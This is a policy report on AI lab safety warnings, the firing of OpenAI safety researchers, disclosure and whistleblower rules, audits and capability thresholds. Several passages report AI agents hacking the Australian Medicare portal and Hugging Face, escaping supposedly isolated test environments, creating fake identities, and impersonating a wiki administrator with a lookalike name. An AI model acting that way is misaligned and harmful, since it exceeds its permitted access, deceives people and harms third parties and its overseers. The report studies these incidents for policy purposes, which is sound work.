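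Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but Nolan (2026) says in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that it was new for important staff still at Anthropic to agree publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He did not doubt Anthropic's effort, but wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Later that month he quoted an essay by Amodei on slowing frontier AI development and wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

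Hubinger's 10% estimate is the most quoted of these remarks but probably the least informative. It depends on his general views about future AI, so an outsider who shared them could arrive at the same number. It is also almost impossible to check, because the estimate may have been reasonable even if humanity survives the decade. His remark that Anthropic has no plan is much better evidence, because a senior alignment researcher is very well placed to know whether his company has one, and he had little to gain by admitting that it doesn't.

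These warnings had some effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that the heads of frontier companies added to that attention by calling for a slowdown. Within days, Altman also promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators soon became part of a dispute. Around the end of September 2026, it dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped run the company's programme of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement used.

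The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in an open letter on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each described a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody specified what he had done wrong |
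| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about a secret technique behind GPT-6 Astra that could make models harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limit such techniques. They also said OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, because nobody had run one like it before. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

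OpenAI rejected this. It said in a public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

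OpenAI has not described any specific violation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), so outsiders can't tell who is right. METR, which might know more about Korbak's conduct, declined to comment. Employers often have good reasons to keep quiet about dismissals, and the three researchers have just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses. Both sides could be partly right. Wang, for example, accepts that she opened a sensitive email but says it was an accident. Still, the researchers had already made their own versions public, so OpenAI could have said which rules it believed they broke without revealing much confidential information.

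OpenAI had previously fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he wrote about its security. The official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers.

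For anyone trying to learn about unreleased models, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. Korbak was one of the main people through whom METR, and so the public, learned what had happened at Hugging Face. Employees who don't know what he did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible.

### How much a warning should change anyone's mind

Insiders have an advantage because they have seen the model and its test results. But whether they give a warning doesn't prove whether a model is dangerous, since some staff also worry about harmless models and others keep quiet about dangerous ones.

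The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a reader thinks a new internal model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Staff would warn the public in 80% of dangerous cases and in 40% of harmless ones. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and staff would warn about 80 of them. Staff would also warn about 360 of the 900 harmless models, so only 80 of the 440 warnings would be correct. A warning would therefore raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 18%. The model would still probably be harmless, but an 18% chance of serious danger may be more than enough reason to delay a release.

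Staff warnings could well have a high false-alarm rate. People who worry about AI are more likely than others to take safety jobs, and the most worried of them are more likely to talk to a journalist. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and one in 20 would be alarmed by any powerful new model. Then even a harmless model would alarm 150 people, several times the number needed for an article with two dozen sources.

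Having many sources also adds less evidence than it seems to. In the illustration, a warning doubles the odds that the model is dangerous. If 24 people each independently gave such a warning, the odds would double 24 times and the danger would be practically certain. But colleagues read the same test results, discuss them and hear the same rumours, so two dozen of them may have little more evidence than one or two well-placed people. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack, which the public already knew about, contributed to Coxon's resignation, so he too was acting partly on shared information.

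Confidentiality removes the details that would let outsiders check a warning, and it also affects what researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that research at OpenAI into the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, also complained of tighter limits on his publications.

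Many people also suspect that these warnings are advertising. Brundage hoped to be more persuasive from outside the industry because, he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), warnings from within it "are often dismissed as hype". A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) wondered whether companies could still get away with claiming that their next model is too amazing to release. The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive describes a forthcoming product. It fits the Axios sources less well, because they were anonymous and criticised their own executives. They also suggested that the companies might be unable to sell their best models, and employees who own shares had little to gain from that message.

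The absence of a warning is also evidence about whether a model is dangerous. In the illustration, a reader who hears no warning should lower the 10% probability of danger to about 3.6%, because staff would probably have spoken up about a dangerous model. Staff who fear dismissal are less likely to speak up, so their silence is weaker evidence that the model is safe. The table compares the original numbers with two other invented cases.

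| Case | Staff warn if dangerous | Staff warn if harmless | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 80% | 40% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Fear halves both rates | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Staff give evidence that others can check | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |

If fear makes all warnings half as common, each remaining warning is exactly as informative as before, but silence is much less reassuring because staff would fail to warn about 60% of the dangerous models instead of 20%. A company that frightens its employees into silence therefore benefits less from having no complaints, at least among people who understand why there are none.

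### Better warnings

The last row of the table shows how much checkable evidence could help. A useful warning would name the model, describe the test and give the number of failures and attempts. An outside evaluator could try to reproduce a result such as "The model left its test environment in 14 of 500 runs." Staff often can't publish such details without breaking their agreements or helping attackers, but they could give them to an evaluator with access to the model, who could then publish a judgement. This depends on staff being free to talk to evaluators, and the dismissals put that freedom in doubt.

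It would also help if staff made testable predictions, such as that an internal model will break into an outside company's systems within six months. They could lodge these confidentially with a third party for others to score later. Over several years, the scores would show which staff raise the alarm about everything and which are worth listening to. No lab has published such a record.

Instead of relying on volunteers, a company could also survey everyone who has used a model, asking the same questions anonymously before each release. If 40% thought the newest model was unsafe to release, compared with 10% for the previous three, outsiders would learn far more than they can from a phrase like "many employees". Such a survey would still measure opinions, and it could be badly designed, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows. But it would include people who are not worried,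 whom journalists have little reason to quote.

Warnings deserve more weight when the speaker risks losing something by giving them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His willingness to give up that much is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people often misjudge risks. Requiring such a sacrifice for every warning would be a bad policy, because only the bravest or most alarmed employees would speak.

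### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

Some of the staff in the Axios report want companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. This can reduce misuse, because a criminal can't get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon from an unreleased model unless someone steals its weights. Withholding a model can also give defenders time, as when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could fix their software first.

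Keeping a model unreleased does much less about a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training, and recent incidents support this. The model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. Anthropic has also reported four security exercises that were supposed to be isolated, in which its models carried out unauthorised activity against real systems (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*).

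The agents that took over a German wiki, an incident OpenAI was slow to disclose, also impersonated one of its administrators. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that they created an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody fairly objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person with bad intentions, though the choice of word makes no difference to the wiki's owner.

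Internal use may even be riskier per task. Companies test and train models without some of the safeguards they put on public products, and give them access to valuable code and computers. OpenAI showed how much difference the public set-up can make when it repeated its security test with ChatGPT's software. But a released model handles far more tasks, so the total risk could be higher after release. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two.

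A company that withholds its best model also loses the help of outsiders, so fewer people can notice a problem. The staff who want to withhold models from the public may be right, but withholding them would also require much stricter controls on internal use.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it earns money by releasing models. That a withheld model can still be unsafe doesn't show that releasing it is safe. A company shouldn't release a model that its staff can't control in the laboratory, and it probably shouldn't give that model broad access inside the company either. The other option that staff raised, to stop training new models, would prevent accidents like the one that began during OpenAI's training in May, but only at the companies that stopped. Those companies would still need controls on their existing models.

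## Rules on disclosure, outside testing and whistleblowing

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its unreleased models and, unless a law requires otherwise, decides how much of it to share. Regulators usually learn about a model when the developer releases it or after something has gone wrong, sometimes long after.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government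 health institute.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
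| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Albanese complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The harm was small, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

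A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. Such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so one would have affected only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery on 12 August and its report on 10 September. A 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August, which was still 57 days after the breach. For most of the delay, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and a reporting rule does little good unless companies must also look for incidents. OpenAI was also unaware for a while of what its agent had done to Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI.

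### What existing rules require

California, New York and the EU all have rules for the developers of the most powerful models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report on internal use that would satisfy all three. It finds that the rules overlap enough to make this possible, although their wording differs.

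California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

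The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outsiders took part in them, though it does not have to involve outsiders.

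New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies less time to report incidents and creates a dedicated office to oversee the companies.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm.

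| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must predict | Whether its models could foreseeably cause a catastrophe, including through internal use | Much the same | Which systemic risks a model poses, and when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier |
| When | At release; for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Much the same | Before release, with updates afterwards |
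| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and in most cases independent evaluators |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a real forecast from developers. A company has to estimate when it will first have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions. These estimates would be much more useful if the AI Office later published how accurate they had been.

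None of the three sets of rules would clearly have helped Australia. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Stealing routine health statistics probably meets neither test, so the 15-day reporting deadline would probably not have applied. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to an office in California, not to the government whose website its agent had hacked.

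These definitions also fit poorly with what developers can predict. A small breach is often the best available warning of a large one, as the agents' message board in May was of the attack on Hugging Face. A law that makes companies report only disasters, or near-disasters they recognise as such, leaves regulators without the data they need to predict serious incidents.

The quarterly schedule leaves another gap. If a company starts using a much stronger model the day after it sends California a summary, nearly three months can pass before the next one. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, a period that could easily fall between two summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the deployment is safe. They would have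 companies leave some confidential material, mainly signs that an employee might misuse the model, out of the public version and send it only to regulators.

The EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover a model that the company never releases. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because the reports it requires on internal use don't depend on a release.

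### Three federal bills

The US has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a long draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan turned its core into the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December.

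*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
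| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and liability for harm to third parties |
| Reach over a model that is never released | Partial | Weak | Strong |

The SAFE AI Act would cover unreleased models most directly, because evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require a licence only to release a model, which could give companies a reason to keep a worrying model internal, where it can still do damage.

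The FRONTIER Act falls in between. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), says catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which includes internal work. Large developers would have had to undergo an independent audit every year, publish a redacted version of it and report serious incidents, but they would not have had to report publicly on a model's capabilities until they deployed it. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the government could also have suspended a model's development. An auditor could therefore have learned about an unreleased model, but perhaps a year after staff had begun using it.

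Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals with only one kind of internal use. It would track how good frontier systems are becoming at AI research. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides justifies the bill partly on the ground that labs' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees.

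The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the most interesting part of the three bills for anyone who doubts that models are predictable. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Tests and licences work only if somebody foresees the problem. A company that has to pay for damage has a reason to use everything its staff know, including the vague unease that OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. Liability wouldn't be enough for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Victims would also first have to find out whose agent did the damage. In a June 2026 paper on federal proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability as the hardest part to pin down and the part that would give the other duties consequences.

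Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can do has been doubling every four months. If that continued, models would by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as when the bill passed (2^(18/4)). Rules that name specific abilities or tests would probably be out of date by the time they took effect.

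Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

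The word "foreseeable" is the main weakness. Anthropic did not foresee how good Mythos Preview would be at hacking, and it had better information than any regulator. A government that had to prove a disaster was imminent could usually act only after tests had already shown something alarming. That standard may be reasonable for a permanent ban, but it is too strict for a pause of a few weeks for more tests.

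### Terms for outside assessors

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract.

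The usual worry about such arrangements is that the company pays the evaluator. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That condition is necessary but too weak, because evaluators know a company can replace them the next year if it dislikes their findings.

There is good evidence from another industry that auditors' independence matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants polluted less. AI evaluations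 are harder to check than pollution readings, so evaluators are probably more tempted to please their clients.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could charge every large developer a fee and assign the assessors itself, which would copy the most important parts of the Gujarat experiment.

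METR accepts free model access and tokens from companies, which creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would. But an evaluator that can lose its access depends on the company almost as much as one that can lose its income, so a legal right of access would make METR more independent than better funding would.

Redaction raises a similar problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the public could not tell whether every cut was justified. SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full version for five years. A better rule would require companies to send the full version to the regulator at once. It would also let the assessor say publicly, without giving details, that a redaction had changed the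 impression a reader would get, so that readers would know how far to trust the rest.

A company should not be able to withdraw quietly from a voluntary assessment, as it could in METR's pilot. The simplest remedy is to announce every assessment at the start, with the names of the companies and a date for the report. Withdrawal would then be public even if the reasons were not. A legal duty would go further, and more than a dozen organisations asked the Senate for one in September. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they call for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

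METR has also proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk that companies lose control of frontier models during development. METR is right to focus on development, because a company can lose control of a model long before release. It is also right to treat the public as a separate audience, because most of the rules above send the most useful information to a regulator. That is enough if the regulator is competent and willing to act, but voters deciding whether they want stricter rules would see only the redacted summaries.

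### What whistleblower law protects

An assessor who spends a few weeks at a company has to know where to look, and staff are most likely to tell them. SB 53 protects staff from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

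So an engineer who trains models and happens to notice something worrying may not qualify for protection. A safety researcher who sees a small but strange incident may not qualify either, unless it already points to a catastrophe. In effect, employees must risk their jobs on a forecast that their own companies find hard to make. A better test would be whether the employee honestly and reasonably believed the information was relevant to a serious risk.

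The list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators and journalists. A researcher who tells METR about a problem without permission therefore has no clear protection under the act, which makes the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals more worrying. OpenAI staff informed the public better than any official channel did when they told journalists that the company had known for weeks about the agents on the German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

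Companies can fairly object that they can't let 3,000 people each decide which secrets to give to reporters. A sensible compromise would be to add accredited evaluators to the law's list of protected recipients, since they can keep secrets and judge whether a concern is technical or trivial. The law could protect disclosures to the press only after the other routes had failed.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Its reach is limited because most of the staff who train frontier models work in the US. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

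In Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The organisations that wrote to the Senate listed such protections as important but did not include them in their minimum demands. The protections arguably belong among those demands, because a mandatory audit is much weaker if employees are afraid to talk to the auditor.

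### Objections

Industry groups object most often that developers could lose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put developers' secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is legitimate, since a single training method can be worth billions. But governments already inspect drug factories and banks without publishing their secrets, and an assessor can measure how often a model breaks out of its test environment without learning how the company trained it. The objection is stronger for assessments of how fast research is progressing, because assessors would need to examine the secrets themselves.

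Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that when Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated models from the two companies, one of the agents created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Sending a model to more testers creates more places it could escape or be stolen from. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the company, so the model wouldn't have to be sent anywhere. It could still escape, because a company's own test environment can fail, as OpenAI's did in July. Outside testers should have to meet the same containment standards as developers and report their own accidents, as the British institute did.

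The direct cost of outside assessment is small for the companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Even if a year of such work cost $1 million, the assessment would have cost about $500,000, which is about four minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The penalties also look weak by this measure, since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in roughly every eight minutes. Delay is a more serious problem, especially if a company has to wait for approval while a competitor abroad does not. A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision would limit the delay, provided that the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

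The objection that regulators know less than the labs is correct. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement for approval before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs it. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would therefore rely on private experts. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because technology moves faster than law. The Gujarat study gives reason for caution, because competition may reward the most lenient verifier if companies can choose among them. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent. That seems the better option if Congress will pay enough to hire good ones.

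Regulators can also check a developer's claims without understanding the model better than the developer does. Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on why their work had sped up, so regulators would not have settled the question either. But they can demand the raw numbers, ask what would change the company's mind, and notice when a public statement is stronger than the private evidence supports, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

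The most persuasive objection to disclosure rules is that the reports become a formality. Companies learn which phrases satisfy a regulator, lawyers remove anything definite, and after a few years nobody reads the reports. A developer can always write that it considered a risk and found it acceptable, and that statement will still be true if the model later surprises everyone.

Requiring numerical forecasts would make this harder. Before each large training run, a developer could give the regulator its probability that the model will reach each dangerous ability on a fixed list, and report afterwards which ones it reached. A company might give each of ten abilities a 5% chance and then find that its model has four of them. If the forecasts were sound and independent, the chance of four or more would be about one in 1,000. They would not be fully independent, since one jump in general capability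 can bring several abilities at once, so a single bad result would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests. After several models, the regulator would know whether the company tends to underestimate its models' abilities, and could demand wider safety margins if it does.

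## Limits on capability when capability is hard to predict

Disclosure rules let a developer build whatever it likes as long as it reports what it has built. A limit on capability goes further by requiring the developer to stop or add safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability. Someone therefore has to detect when a model reaches that level or, preferably, predict it.

### How a capability threshold works

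Several leading companies already set limits for themselves in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for that ability, a company can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

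Under the policy, the company promises that if a model reaches the threshold, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that such promises suit people with very different beliefs about how fast AI is progressing, because the safeguards are required only if the capability appears. Sixteen companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But the promises depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy judged that capability tests were not on track to fill that role.

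A threshold at the level where danger begins is too high, because models keep improving between tests. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes about half the time. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours. If horizons double every d months and tests come T months apart, then between tests they grow by a factor of

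2^(T/d)

With a doubling time of four months and tests every six months, capability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model just below 40 hours at one test could have a successor at 113 hours by the next. The company should therefore set its alarm at 40/2.8, or about 14 hours. If it also needs two months to install the safeguards, it must allow for eight months of growth, which raises the factor to four and lowers the alarm to 10 hours. Testing every month, with the same installation time, would raise the alarm to about 24 hours, so more frequent tests allow a narrower margin.

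The margin depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates, from different periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm for a danger level of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 15 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 times | 10 hours |

The middle estimate is close to the four months that Anthropic uses. The fastest may be too fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, released in 2024, at about six minutes, so some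 of the growth since then came from this easier range. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the estimated horizon of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A cautious company would plan for the shorter doubling time.

It also has to allow for errors in the tests. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Allowing for this as well as for six months of growth lowers the alarm from 14 hours to about six. If the measurements are right, the alarm could then go off almost 11 months before models become dangerous. A company would have to pay for safeguards long before they were needed, and one under commercial pressure will be tempted to narrow the margin.

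### When models outgrow the tests

Testers can reliably estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough of their tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, testers have to extrapolate beyond the hardest tasks, and one or two results can change the estimate substantially. METR's January set had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

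*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company with a danger threshold of 40 hours could not have told from this result whether the model was far below the threshold or well past it. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

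Replacing the tasks can also change the estimate for a model that hasn't changed. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A company with a three-hour threshold would have found GPT-5 below it on the old tasks and above it on the new ones.

By November 2026, METR was reporting that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models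 had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

The best models still fail some tasks, but people have to grade many of these tasks, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. The usual figures also don't show how reliable a model is. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants to hand its research over to AI, but much less to a criminal who can try an attack 50 times and needs only one success.

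A test that has become too easy for models can no longer show that a new model is safe. The company then has to treat the capability threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with its third safety level in May 2025, or rely on its staff's opinions. Treating it as crossed is the better default, because otherwise a company would benefit from having poor tests.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D acceleration depends on more than tests. According to Cotra, the version of its policy in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

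In an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

The word "expect" made a practical difference. METR was highly uncertain about its estimate of a doubling, so under a rule that required observation, Anthropic could honestly have kept saying it wasn't sure. The word "plausibly" helps in the same way, since nobody could say exactly how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Letting a forecast trigger the duties also gives a company time to prepare before the model exists.

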